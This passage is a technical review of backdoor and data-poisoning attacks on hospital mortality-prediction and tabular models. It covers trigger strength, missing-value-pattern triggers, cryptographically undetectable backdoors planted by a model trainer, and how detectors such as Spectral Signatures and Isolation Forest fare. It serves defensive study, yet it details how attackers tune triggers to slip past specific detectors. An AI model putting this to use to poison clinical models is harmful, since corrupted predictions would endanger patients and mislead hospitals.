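The model responds most strongly when the training trigger's squared distance is about one divided by the poisoning rate, or a distance of 4.5 at a 5% rate and 10 at 1%. A trigger at that distance roughly doubles the variance along its own direction, whatever the poisoning rate. A defender who can whiten with the clean covariance should then detect it, unless the table has nearly as many cells as records.

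The first row is more worrying because the training trigger, at a distance of 1.6, is invisible in the covariance of the whole dataset and at the edge of visibility among the "died" stays. The attack still works 83% of the time when the attacker adds a stronger version of the trigger at test time. The defender's best chance is also at test time, when the distance test catches about a quarter of the triggered records. Counting deaths would also reveal the changed labels.

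No one seems to have tried this on patient records. The calculation assumes a linear model that extrapolates from a faint trigger to a strong one, and a neural network might not extrapolate as reliably.

*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports another trade-off from experiments on image models. Attacks that are harder to detect are also easier for a defender to remove by repairing the model.

### Where distance stops predicting power

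With regularisation, the link is no longer exact, because the penalty changes each variance s² in the formula to s² + λ/τ. In the two-reading example, if λ/τ is 1, the variances of 4 and 0.25 become 5 and 1.25. The low-variance direction still gives more effect per unit of raw size, but its advantage in squared strength falls from 16-fold to 4-fold.

With regularisation, a trigger in the high-variance direction has more effect than one at the same Mahalanobis distance in the low-variance direction. Triggers of length 4 and length 1 both have a squared distance of 4, but the regularised model responds as if their squared distances were 3.2 and 0.8. An attacker can therefore strengthen a trigger without making it easier to detect by using the directions in which patients already vary most.

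A temporal-covariance trigger does this. For heart rate with an hourly correlation of 0.95, and λ/τ equal to the variable's own variance, it keeps about 16% of its squared distance, compared with about 4% for white noise. This difference is a better argument for the temporal-covariance trigger than Joe and colleagues' visual comparison, but its importance depends on how heavily the hospital regularises its model.

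In nonlinear models, a backdoor can be strong and still leave little trace in the trained model. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses kernel regression, which predicts from the labels of similar training records and can stand in for a very wide neural network. He assumes that the poisoned records form a tight cluster and measures visibility by input curvature, the matrix that he and Flynn had earlier proposed for finding triggers. For a common kernel, the size of the trigger's mark on this matrix is

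$$\text{curvature}=\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\text{change in prediction})^2$$

where r is the distance from the triggered test record to the poisoned cluster and ℓ is the distance over which the model treats records as similar. When r shrinks from half of ℓ to a twentieth, the curvature falls nearly 80-fold, while the change in the prediction gets slightly larger. The model's output is high around the cluster but almost flat there, so its slope gives little away. A linear model has the same slope everywhere and can't hide a trigger like this.

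Granziol found a similar lag in deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where attacks became effective at poisoning rates too low for the trigger to appear in the curvature. Penalising steep slopes during training weakened the backdoors but reduced accuracy. The result concerns the trained model, so a hospital that holds the training data can still look for poisoned records in the data's covariance.

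The theorems on direction also assume that every poisoned record receives the same addition. The 2021 attack on patient records breaks this assumption because it skips missing cells. Some image attacks go further by computing a new pattern for each picture. The model must then learn something more general than one direction, and neither formula gives the trigger's strength.

### Why no detector finds every backdoor

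*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether all N training records are clean or each has a fixed chance of coming from a backdoored distribution. The detector guesses which case holds, and its risk is the probability that it guesses wrong. Random guessing has a risk of 50%.

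A universal detector has to keep its risk below a chosen level for every possible pair of clean and backdoored distributions. Pichler and colleagues limit these to pairs that differ enough for someone who knew both distributions to classify a single record almost without error.

Even so, universal detection fails. If the number of possible records is infinite, every detector faces some pair for which it does no better than a coin toss. This holds even if the defender has the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. If there are K possible records, a risk of R requires approximately

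$$N \ge \sqrt{\beta K \ln\frac{1}{2R}}$$

where β is the overlap allowed between the two distributions. With R at 10% and β at 0.001, the paper's minimum is 100,000 records for a small heart-disease table and a billion for a table of census data. For the intensive-care benchmark, even if each of the 816 cells could only be "high" or "low", the formula would require more than 10¹²¹ stays.

An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean records are spread evenly over all K possible values. The attacker makes a secret list of one thousandth of these values and draws every poisoned record from it. Anyone with the list could recognise the poisoned records almost every time, but without it each one looks like a clean record. The defender's only clue is repetition, because values drawn from a shorter list repeat sooner. As with shared birthdays in a classroom, repeats become likely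 only when the number of draws approaches the square root of the length of the list.

The problem is so hard because the defender does not know the attack. A defender who knows both distributions can compare how well each explains the data, as the matched filter does for a known trigger. This works very well when the distributions differ this much.

There is also a positive result for very small tables. A table with only capillary refill and the outcome, each with two categories, has four possible records. At a 5% poisoning rate and 17,903 stays, the theorem guarantees a detector with a risk of about 3%, but only if poisoned records fall almost entirely in combinations that clean patients almost never have, which is hard to imagine in so small a table.

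### How detectors still work in practice

All of this is consistent with the detection rates calculated earlier, which apply to one family of attacks, where someone adds a constant trigger to records with a known covariance. A detector can work well within that family even if it fails on some strange pair of distributions.

Pichler and colleagues explain the difference through out-of-distribution detection, the task of deciding whether new data come from the same source as known clean data. A defender with clean reference records faces this task when checking a training set. If the possible distributions are restricted enough to make the task learnable, a defender with enough clean records can do almost as well as someone who knows the trigger's distribution. To use this result, a defender has to find restrictions that are true of hospital data and that a real attacker can't easily get around.

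In a toy example, an attacker evades a detector by knowing which direction it tests. The detector reduces each two-variable record to its value along that direction and tests whether the values follow the expected bell curve. The attacker chooses a trigger that leaves the distribution of these values unchanged. With half of 150 records poisoned, the model's decision boundary moved, but the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and raised no alarm. A test along another direction could have found the shift. Similarly, if a hospital tests only its blood-pressure columns, an attacker has good reason to put the trigger in the glucose column.

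Pichler and colleagues also complain that almost all published defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false-positive rate for clean ones.

### Triggers that look like real features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more concrete argument in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other pictures as cats when a hat was added to them. The altered training pictures were unusual but plausible, and their labels were correct.

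An attacker may not need to change the training data. ImageNet contains a class of tennis balls, and adding a small ball to a picture of something else can make a model classify it as a tennis ball. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. Checking the training records can't reveal these natural backdoors, because the records contain no poisoned examples.

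An attacker could use a rare but genuine clinical pattern as a trigger, such as a short fever with a slow heart rate, by copying it into records labelled "died" and later into a new patient's readings. Its values and combinations would all occur in clean data, so a Mahalanobis test would give it no higher a score than the real cases. A group test might find the enlarged subgroup, but it couldn't show whether an attacker or a disease had produced it.

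Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption, stated or not. Some defences assume that poisoned records can be separated from clean ones using a model's internal features. Others assume that the trigger is small, that poisoned records don't help the model on clean data, or that features shared by many clean records are enough for good predictions. An attacker can try to violate whichever assumption the defender relies on.

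Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's predictions on other examples that have it. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, and a defender would then have no reason to single out the attacker's trigger.

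They estimated strength without knowing the feature by training 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measuring how each example affected the predictions for every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly supported one another and removed the highest-scoring 10%. In one test with 1.5% of the examples poisoned, accuracy on triggered images recovered from 20% to 85%.

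The assumption initially failed in a test with 5% of the examples poisoned. Training on half of the dataset already included so many triggers that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The score that should separate poisoned from clean examples reached only 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on random subsets containing 30% of the data raised it to 99.3%. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate would have to try several subset sizes.

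This approach may be more practical for hospital models than for image models, since 100,000 logistic regressions take far less compute to train than 100,000 neural networks. The bigger difficulty is that the strongest feature in intensive-care data could easily be a real sign of approaching death. Automatically deleting records with that feature would then remove some of the most important training examples.

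### When the trainer plants the backdoor

All the attackers discussed so far tamper with data that someone else uses to train the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest firm that trains the model itself. The training records can be clean, so no statistic computed from them will reveal the backdoor.

One of their constructions adds a hidden check to a finished model. The check treats part of each input as a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the check takes over the model's output. The firm can sign an input by slightly changing some of its values, such as the last digits of a number. The proof assumes that standard cryptography is secure, and it shows that someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find an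 input that triggers the check. Someone reading the model's code might still notice it.

A second construction withstands even that inspection, but it applies only to certain simple networks with one hidden layer. Training such a network normally begins with random numbers. The firm instead uses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, then trains honestly on the customer's data. If certain lattice problems are as hard as assumed, no efficient algorithm, including spectral methods, can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data.

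*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no algorithm can detect, even with unlimited computing power.

These results don't apply to an attacker who can only alter patient records. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their strict sense, and they cite the spectral defence of Tran and colleagues as the reason. A hospital that trains its own model on records it has checked faces an easier problem than one that buys a finished model, because no inspection of a finished model, however careful, can rule out a backdoor.

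Such a hospital still has some protection. In the random-number construction, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can learn the pattern and screen for it. This screening doesn't work against the signature construction, because each input needs its own signature. The hospital could also demand proof that the firm ran the agreed training procedure, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data.

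Adding noise to each record before it enters the model can disrupt small triggers of either kind. But the defender has to know roughly how large the trigger might be, and enough noise to disrupt a large one would also make the predictions for ordinary patients inaccurate.

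## Similarity scores for triggers made of missing values

The 2021 attack changes recorded readings but not which readings are missing. In 2022, Joe and colleagues used the missing values as the trigger. The attacker imposes a fixed pattern of measured and unmeasured cells on each poisoned record. As evidence that this trigger is hard to detect, Joe and colleagues use a similarity score to compare computer-generated patterns with real ones, two at a time. The generated patterns score much like real ones. But each attack seems to put the same pattern on every poisoned record, so a defender could probably detect it by counting duplicate patterns.

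### Why gaps carry information

Many gaps in an intensive-care record reflect someone's judgement. A doctor who suspects liver trouble orders liver tests, and a nurse checks an unstable patient more often. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (2018) calls this informative missingness. In MIMIC-III, Che, Purushotham and colleagues found that how often a variable was missing correlated with the patient's diagnoses and with whether the patient died.

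Missing values alone can predict death fairly well. In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019) gave a logistic regression only a record of which of 36 laboratory tests each patient had received, not the results. It assigned a higher risk to a patient who died within 30 days than to one who didn't about 68% of the time. Sicker patients tended to have fewer missing values.

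In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict death in the next 12 hours based on how often staff recorded each vital sign and laboratory test. It ranked patients correctly 76% of the time, compared with 85% for a model that used the actual values.

Developers therefore often give their models the missingness mask along with the readings. In the intensive-care benchmark, an attacker who can add or delete measurements controls all 816 cells of the mask.

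### Why a random mask looks wrong

An attacker could make a mask by marking each cell as missing independently with a probability of 57%, the share of cells missing in real records. Joe and colleagues point out that an inspector might still notice the mask, because missing values in real records follow a typical pattern.

Shi and colleagues reported that in the first 24 hours of intensive care, oxygen saturation was missing in roughly 11–13% of hours and temperature in 62–66%, depending on the group of patients. At that rate, a 48-hour record would have oxygen saturation in about 42 hours. The coin-toss mask would leave it in about 21, and almost never in more than 30. A defender could detect the mask by counting the measurements in each column.

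The attacker could give each column its own missing rate, but gaps in different columns still wouldn't coincide as they do in real records. Staff often record systolic and diastolic pressure together. If each has a 90% chance of being measured in a given hour, generating their gaps independently would leave one recorded without the other in about 9 of the 48 hours. Sharafoddini and colleagues found even tighter links among laboratory tests, such as a correlation of at least 0.95 between the gaps in two standard kidney tests.

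Joe and colleagues had already warned in their 2021 paper that unrealistic patterns of missing values would make poisoned data easy to detect. They mentioned generating realistic patterns with a statistical model but didn't try it.

### Generating a realistic mask

For the 2022 attack, Joe and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. Its encoder compresses each real mask into a short list of numbers, and its decoder tries to rebuild the mask from that list. Training makes the rebuilt masks more accurate and also pushes the lists towards a normal distribution. The attacker can then draw a random list from that distribution and run it through the decoder to get a new mask. After ten passes through the training data, the network produced masks that they considered realistic enough.

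They say the attack needs no prior knowledge of the clinical variables. It does need real masks to train on, though an attacker could get these from a public database.

The attacker then replaces a patient's mask with the generated one. If the new mask marks a measured cell as missing, the attacker deletes the reading. If it marks an empty cell as measured, the attacker inserts the value the benchmark's filling step would have supplied. Finally, the attacker converts the table back into a list of timed measurements, so the hospital's software recreates the trigger.

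### Results of the attack

Joe and colleagues attacked four models that predict death in hospital: a logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron, an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit, which is similar to an LSTM. They ran each experiment ten times.

The mask trigger needed about 72 poisoned stays (0.4%) to reach the 98% success rate mentioned earlier against logistic regression, compared with about 537 (3%) for the 2021 trigger. It also needed fewer poisoned records against the other three models. *Missing pattern based backdoor attack on medical machine learning model* (2022), a master's thesis on the same attack, gives success rates of 97–99% across the four models with less than 2% of the records poisoned.

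The models also became worse at separating deaths from survivals when the test records carried the trigger. At a 2% poisoning rate, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by up to 0.45 and ended below 0.115, the score for random guessing. When the target label was "died", for example, the models tended to rank survivors whose records carried the trigger above patients who had died. Raising the poisoning rate to 5% made no significant difference.

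On clean records, the models' scores barely changed at a 2% poisoning rate, and the only noticeable drop came from relabelling deaths at a 5% rate. Joe and colleagues also checked calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the share of patients who die. The calibration curves of clean models never differed by more than 0.04 from those of models poisoned at 5%, or at 2% when the target was "survived".

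In another experiment, they aimed the attack at patients who weighed over 80 kg. Poisoning only these patients' records also affected predictions for lighter patients. To limit this, they also added the trigger to some lighter patients' records, at a rate of 2.5%, but left those labels correct. The models then learned to respond to the trigger mainly in heavier patients.

### Why so few records are enough

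The mask trigger is identical every time, unlike the 2021 trigger, whose inconsistency Joe and colleagues blame for its higher poisoning rate.

The size of the mask trigger also affects its distance from the average mask. For any distribution over 816 cells with an invertible covariance matrix, the mean squared Mahalanobis distance from the average is 816. Even a perfectly realistic mask is therefore typically that far from the average, and all poisoned records lie at the same point because they share one mask. The 2021 trigger has a squared distance of only 68 at its greatest strength.

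In the linear-model formula from the previous section, a trigger's effect depends mainly on its squared distance multiplied by the poisoning rate. Before allowing for missing cells, that product is 3.3 for the mask trigger at 0.4% and 2.0 for the older trigger at 3%. The comparison is rough because masks contain only ones and zeros and the models differ from the one in the formula. But it suggests that making a mask realistic hides it from a single-record test without making the poisoned group less distinct.

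### The cosine scores

To measure how realistic the masks were, Joe and colleagues compared 100 clean masks, 100 generated ones and 100 random ones using cosine similarity. For two masks, this is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{number of cells measured in both}}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of measured cells in each. Identical masks score 1, and masks with no measured cell in common score 0.

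Suppose staff measure seven variables in 90% of hours and the other ten in 10%, which leaves about 57% of cells missing. Two masks with this pattern have about 350 measured cells each and share about 277, so their similarity is 0.79. A coin-toss mask shares about 150 cells with either of them and scores 0.43.

Joe and colleagues set thresholds using the similarities between clean masks, then measured the share of clean-to-generated pairs above each threshold. They report 0.45 for the "50th percentile" and 0.81 for the "75th percentile".

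The threshold for the second figure is probably the value that 75% of clean pairs exceed, since the paper describes it as the "top p percentile". It can't be the 75th percentile in the usual sense, because that is higher than the median, so fewer pairs should exceed it, not more.

| Threshold | Share above it if generated masks matched clean ones | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Median of clean pairs | 0.50 | 0.45 |
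| 75th percentile in the usual sense | 0.25 | 0.81 (impossible alongside 0.45) |
| Value exceeded by 75% of clean pairs | 0.75 | 0.81 |

On that reading, the generated masks come close to matching the clean ones. Slightly fewer pairs than expected are very similar (45% instead of 50%) or very dissimilar (19% instead of 25%). Masks that are a little too typical would produce this pattern. A decoder normally outputs a probability for each cell, and rounding these probabilities removes many of the odd gaps found in real records. But the difference could also be chance, because the 10,000 pairs come from only 200 masks.

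Joe and colleagues don't report such shares for random masks. In their heat map of all the similarities, the generated masks look closer to the clean masks than to the random ones.

### What cosine similarity misses

The average similarity between two sets of masks depends almost entirely on how often each cell is measured, and hardly on which cells staff measure together. In the example above, masks generated by drawing each cell independently at the correct rate for its column would also score 0.79 on average against clean masks, but they would record one blood pressure without the other in about 9 hours out of 48. A variational autoencoder may well learn to keep the two pressures together, but we can't tell from these scores whether it did.

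A better test would be to train a classifier to tell clean masks from generated ones and measure its accuracy on new masks. A defender without the attacker's masks could do this by training a similar autoencoder.

The scores also don't depend on the values of the readings. Suppose the attacker applies a generated mask to a typical record from the example. The mask marks about 73 empty cells as measured, and the attacker fills them with exact copies of earlier readings or with defaults. Repeated values are normal for height or a coma score, but it is less normal for a heart rate to stay at exactly 91 across several supposedly separate measurements. A defender could count exact repeats among the cells marked as measured and compare the total with that in clean records. An attacker who expected this could vary the inserted values slightly.

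Joe and colleagues conclude that their masks are "very unlikely to be detected by manual inspection", but they didn't ask anyone to inspect them. They also didn't run a detector, so they have no detection or false-positive rates. Their result does make one simple single-record test look unpromising. A defender who flagged the masks least similar to clean ones would probably miss most of the generated masks.

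### Counting identical masks

A realistic mask can still reveal the attack if it appears too often. All the poisoned records in a trial almost certainly share one mask, though the paper doesn't state this outright. According to its description, the model learns to associate a "particular missing pattern" with the target label, the attacker applies the same pattern at test time, and each of the ten trials used a newly constructed mask.

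The training set would then contain about 72 identical masks at a 0.4% poisoning rate, 358 at 2% and 895 at 5%. A defender could find them in seconds by sorting the masks and counting duplicates. The defender should count them after the software has grouped measurements by hour, since the exact times may differ between records.

Matching patterns of missing values are less suspicious when clean records often share them, as they do in small tables. *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) examined missing values in 20 public datasets, and in 18 of them the ten most common patterns covered over 80% of the rows. A 36-column table of soybean diseases had only nine patterns.

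Wider tables can have far more patterns and still contain many duplicates. An extract from NHANES, a US health survey, had 72 columns and 2,721 patterns among 10,000 rows. Its ten most common patterns covered about 10% of the rows, an average of about 105 rows each. A 0.4% attack on a table of that size would add 40 identical rows, too few to stand out by number alone.

The study excluded time series, and no one seems to have published a count of duplicates among the 816-cell masks. Duplicates should be much rarer there, because the timing of every measurement has to match to the hour. If all 816 cells varied independently, as in the earlier example, the chance of two masks matching would be about 1 in 10⁷⁰. Real cells are strongly linked, but even if only 100 varied independently and determined the rest, the expected number of matches among the 160 million pairs of training stays would be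 less than one.

This estimate could fail for nearly empty records, or for a ward that follows a rigid schedule, so a defender should first run the count on trusted records.

The labels are a further check. Overall mortality is 13.5%, so if 72 stays share a mask and all are labelled "died", chance is not a plausible explanation. If all 72 are labelled "survived", the probability is about 1 in 34,000 for unrelated patients. The version aimed at heavier patients would be harder to detect this way because it gives the mask to records with both labels, but it also creates more copies of the mask to count.

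### How an attacker might avoid the count

An attacker could flip a few cells at random in each poisoned record. If each cell had a 1% chance of changing, hardly any two poisoned masks would match exactly. But they would still differ in only about 16 cells, compared with about 147 for two clean masks in the earlier example. An ordinary computer can search for these near-duplicates by comparing all 160 million pairs.

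A trigger that fixed only a few dozen cells in each patient's mask would be harder to catch with similarity scores. The poisoned records would no longer be near-duplicates, although the pattern in the fixed cells would still appear more often than it should. Joe and colleagues tested only complete masks, so it is unclear how small a pattern the models could learn.

Generating a different mask for every record would completely defeat the search, but it would probably defeat the attack too, because the model would have no constant pattern to learn. If all the masks shared some subtle flaw, the model might learn that flaw, but a defender might find it too.

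At test time, the defender sees only one record and can't count how often a mask repeats. If the defender has already found the trigger's mask in the training data, checking each new record for it is easy and should cause almost no false alarms. A hospital that never saw the training data could keep a log of the masks it processes and use it to detect the trigger the second time it appears, though not the first.

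### Models that don't receive the mask

Joe and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is weaker against a model that doesn't receive the mask. But removing the mask may not remove all the information in it. The benchmark's logistic regression, which Harutyunyan and colleagues designed, doesn't receive the mask, but it does use how many times each variable was measured in seven parts of the stay. A fixed mask produces the same 119 counts in every poisoned record, so the model could learn those instead. Even without counts, filling gaps with the previous reading leaves flat stretches that partly show where the gaps were.

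Che and colleagues' model is probably more exposed to these triggers than most, because it receives the mask directly and also weights old readings according to the time since each variable was last measured.

Leaving out this information may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Shi and colleagues added measurement patterns to a model that already had the readings, the share of patients it ranked correctly rose from 85% to 86%, which was not statistically significant. Sharafoddini and colleagues found gains of up to about four percentage points from adding information about which laboratory tests were missing. In the 20 datasets of *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works*, adding the mask to a logistic regression after filling the gaps hurt its predictions more often than it helped. A hospital can measure the loss on its own clean data by training the model with and without the mask and the measurement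 counts.

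## Detector tests on tables of mixed data

Joe and colleagues didn't run a detector on their triggers, but other researchers have run several on poisoned tables that mix numerical and categorical columns. Their results are the closest there is to a direct test of the claim that a simple method can find a trigger in patient records, but the data differ from patient records in important ways. Each row describes a loan, a patch of forest or a particle collision instead of a patient, and has no time axis. A trigger in such a table can't be smooth or jagged from hour to hour, so these tests can't show whether white noise is easier to detect than a temporal-covariance trigger. They do show that common detectors are often bad at finding a trigger made of plausible values.

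### Values outside the range

In a 2023 study, revised in 2025, Pleiter and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. For an out-of-bounds trigger, the attacker sets a column to its maximum value plus 10% of its range. If heart rates in a table ran from 30 to 220, the trigger would be 239. For an in-bounds trigger, the attacker sets three columns to their most common values.

They tried both on four public tables: forest cover types (CovType, 581,000 rows), particle collisions (HIGGS, 11 million), loans (589,000) and sky survey objects (100,000). The main targets were TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer, three neural networks designed for tables. They also attacked XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and DeepFM, another neural network.

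The out-of-bounds trigger needed very few poisoned records. On the forest table, 37 of them (0.01% of the training set) were enough to backdoor TabNet. Even when the attacker chose the least suitable column, a poisoning rate of 3% gave almost complete success in all but one case.

Pleiter and colleagues didn't run a range check, but one with limits set from clean data would almost certainly catch the trigger, because every triggered record falls outside those limits at both training and test time. False alarms should also be rare. If a new patient resembles the 17,903 training stays in the intensive-care benchmark, they have about a 1 in 17,904 chance of setting a new maximum for a given variable. With a maximum and a minimum for each of 17 variables, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.2%.

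The limits must not come from the suspect data. If the defender uses the largest heart rate in the poisoned table as the limit, no patient will exceed it, because the limit will be the trigger value of 239. The defender would then have to notice that dozens or hundreds of patients share exactly that heart rate. A limit based on what is physically possible may also be too loose, since a heart rate of 239 is extreme but possible.

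Columns with tall, narrow distributions tended to make good triggers and evenly spread ones poor triggers, which fits the theorem that a trigger has the most effect in a direction where clean records vary least. A simpler explanation may account for part of the difference: the rule "10% beyond the range" produces triggers of very different strengths. The trigger value is only about 2 standard deviations from the mean in an evenly spread column, but nearly 6 in a bell-shaped column with half a million rows.

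### Common values in a rare combination

An in-bounds trigger passes any range check, because each value is the most common one in its column. The model can still learn the trigger if the three values rarely occur together.

Suppose a hospital with a large maternity ward keeps one table for all its patients. The most common age is 0. Staff record newborns' weights to the gram but round adults' weights to the nearest kilogram, so the most common weight is 70 kg. Each value is the most common in its column, but no real patient is aged 0 and weighs 70 kg. Plausible combinations can also be rare. If the most common value in each of three unrelated columns covers 5% of rows, only about 1 row in 8,000 has all three.

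Pleiter and colleagues confirmed that no clean record contained their chosen combination. In their tests of other values, setting the three columns to their minimum or maximum worked at poisoning rates of 0.4% or less in nearly every case, while the most common values needed up to 3%. An attacker who wants inconspicuous values may therefore have to poison several times as many records, which makes the poisoning easier to detect with a group test.

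One possible test would count how often combinations of values occur. A table with 17 columns has 680 sets of three columns, and a computer can quickly list the most frequent combinations in each set. A combination that appears in 3% of the suspect table's records and never in a trusted table would be easy to spot. Pleiter and colleagues didn't try this test. It only works for a trigger that overwrites values, because adding a fixed amount to each patient's own reading produces values that differ from one record to the next.

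*Associative poisoning*, an attack on models that generate data, also exploits checks that treat columns separately. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes how an attacker can make two features occur together more or less often without changing either feature's distribution. The paper suggests measuring the association between every pair of features, then comparing the most suspicious pairs with a small trusted dataset or asking an expert to review them. For numerical columns, the comparison with trusted data is close to comparing two covariance matrices.

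The in-bounds trigger doesn't work on every table. In later tests at a 2% poisoning rate, it succeeded on only 2–19% of triggered records from a census table of 32,561 people. One plausible reason is that most people in that table have no capital gains or losses, so the most common values often occur together. Many clean records would then already contain the trigger, leaving the model little to learn from it.

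### Spectral Signatures and an attacker who adapts

Pleiter and colleagues then tested Spectral Signatures, which Tran and colleagues had developed on images. They took the 64 internal features that feed TabNet's last layer, scored every training record along the direction of greatest variation, and plotted the scores of poisoned and clean records as histograms.

The two groups were clearly separated for most triggers. They were less clearly separated for the in-bounds trigger on the forest table, and they overlapped on HIGGS. These judgements are again based on pictures, but they are better than the judgements about patient records because these pictures show a detector's output. Without a threshold, the pictures don't give a detection rate or a false-positive rate.

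Detection failed on HIGGS because a clean model already put most records with that trigger in the target class, so poisoned records could get the target label without unusual internal features. Much of the attack's apparent success there would have happened without poisoning. This case resembles the natural backdoors described earlier.

An attacker can produce this overlap on purpose. Pleiter and colleagues considered an attacker who knows that the defender will use Spectral Signatures, and who therefore picks the trigger values that are most common in the target class instead of in the whole table. This makes the poisoned records more similar to the genuine records of that class, and the detector mostly failed to tell them apart.

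On the forest table, the poisoned records still formed a visible hump of their own. But a forest type that the attacker hadn't targeted had a similar hump, made entirely of clean records. A defender who didn't know which records were poisoned could easily have deleted the clean ones instead.

### A trigger built to look typical

In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) built this kind of adaptation into the trigger. Their attack first turns categories into numbers, so that one set of additions can alter every column. It then searches for additions that push records towards the target class, with a penalty on the distance between the altered record and the most common value in each column. Finally, it turns the numbers back into categories, so the published table looks like any other.

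The researchers attacked TabNet, SAINT, FT-Transformer and XGBoost on five tables, including the forest, collision and census data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the models usually put more than 90% of triggered records in the target class. On the census table, where the in-bounds trigger had failed, the new trigger had a success rate of 93–99.6% when 2% of the data was poisoned. The attacker in these tests could read the whole training set. When the attacker could read only a tenth of it, the success rate was still 88–95% on the census table but fell to 52–83% on a smaller table of bank customers.

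Tajalli and colleagues then ran two standard outlier detectors, Isolation Forest and DBSCAN, and published the counts for the census and forest tables. The table below adds what a defender would find by flagging the same number of records at random.

| | Isolation Forest, census | Isolation Forest, forest | DBSCAN, census | DBSCAN, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | 520 | 9,296 | 520 | 9,296 |
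| Poisoned records found | 0 | 0 | 94 | 2,123 |
| Expected from random flagging | 10 | 186 | 285 | 1,304 |
| Clean records wrongly flagged | 520 (2%) | 9,296 (2%) | 14,204 (56%) | 63,079 (14%) |

### Why Isolation Forest found nothing

Isolation Forest flagged 2% of the records in each table, exactly as many as the attacker had poisoned, but every flagged record was clean. Random flagging would have done better, catching about 10 of the 520 poisoned records in the census table and 186 of the 9,296 in the forest table. The probability of missing every poisoned record by chance is about 1 in 40,000 for the census table and negligible for the forest table.

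The poisoned records must therefore have looked more typical than the average clean record, probably because of the attack's penalty. A record with common values in most columns resembles many others, so Isolation Forest needs many random splits to isolate it. Moving records towards the most common values makes them harder to isolate than they were before.

The CatBack trigger is designed to pull records towards the average. In the calculation for patient records, a temporal-covariance trigger of strength 2 had a milder effect of this kind, moving about 16% of altered records closer to the average patient. Most records still moved away because that trigger was random.

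A lower threshold might not help much. Isolation Forest ranks all records from most to least unusual, and the counts show only that the poisoned ones were not in the top 2%. If they were mostly near the bottom of the ranking, a defender would have to flag nearly the whole table to reach them. The defender could instead check whether one label has more very typical records than it does in trusted data, though nobody seems to have tried this.

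### DBSCAN and a misprinted score

DBSCAN did badly on the census table in a different way, flagging 56% of the clean records but only 18% of the poisoned ones. Its settings were almost certainly wrong, since it treated more than half of the clean records as outliers. The radius was probably too small for this table. The result is still informative because the detector again flagged poisoned records at a lower rate than clean ones.

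On the forest table, DBSCAN did better than chance. It flagged 23% of the poisoned records and 14% of the clean ones, so it found about 1.6 times as many poisoned records as random flagging would. But 97% of its flags were false, so it isn't useful in practice.

The paper understates this result. It summarises each test by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of poisoned records found with the share of flags that are correct:

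$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{found}}{2\times\text{found}+\text{false flags}+\text{missed}}$$

DBSCAN's score on the census table, calculated from the counts, is 188/14,818, or 0.013, which matches the printed score. On the forest table it is 4,246/74,498, or 0.057, but the paper prints 0.0143 and states that DBSCAN never exceeded 0.02. Flagging every record in either table would score 0.039. DBSCAN scores well below that on the census data and, with the corrected figure, slightly above it on the forest data.

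These counts come from testing both detectors at one poisoning rate and with one target label. The paper describes the counts for the other tables as similar but doesn't include them. A fairer test would vary the thresholds and measure how many poisoned records each detector finds at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%.

### Defences that inspect the model

Tajalli and colleagues also tested Spectral Signatures. They gave the defender the true poisoning rate, which a hospital would not know, and the defender removed one and a half times that share of the records. At a 2% rate, in what they considered the worst conditions for the attacker, the method failed in more than three quarters of cases. It mostly worked on the table of bank customers, the smallest of the five. On the other tables, the scores usually looked the same for the target class as for the other classes, so the defender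 deleted clean records from every class.

By contrast, Pleiter and colleagues found clear separation for most of their triggers. Their simpler triggers put identical values into every poisoned record. The CatBack additions leave each record with its own values, and they can be quite small when the search concentrates on records already close to the target class. Smaller additions made the attack harder to detect, but also less effective on the bank table.

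Two other defences, Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, found nothing, though they couldn't have found anything in most of the tables. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes a model give each label, and suspects a label that needs an unusually small change. Beatrix compares the correlations among a model's internal features. Both then score each label by how far it lies from the median label, relative to the typical distance.

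With only two labels, that score is always 1/1.4826, or 0.6745, under the standard formula, because the median is the midpoint between the two labels and both are equally far from it. Beatrix uses the logarithm of the score, which is −0.394. It gave this result in 11 of the 12 tests on tables with two classes, although the underlying measure of discrepancy ranged from about 15 to 102. Neural Cleanse gave a score between 0.66 and 0.68 in 11 of its 12 tests on the same tables. The alarm threshold was 2 for both detectors.

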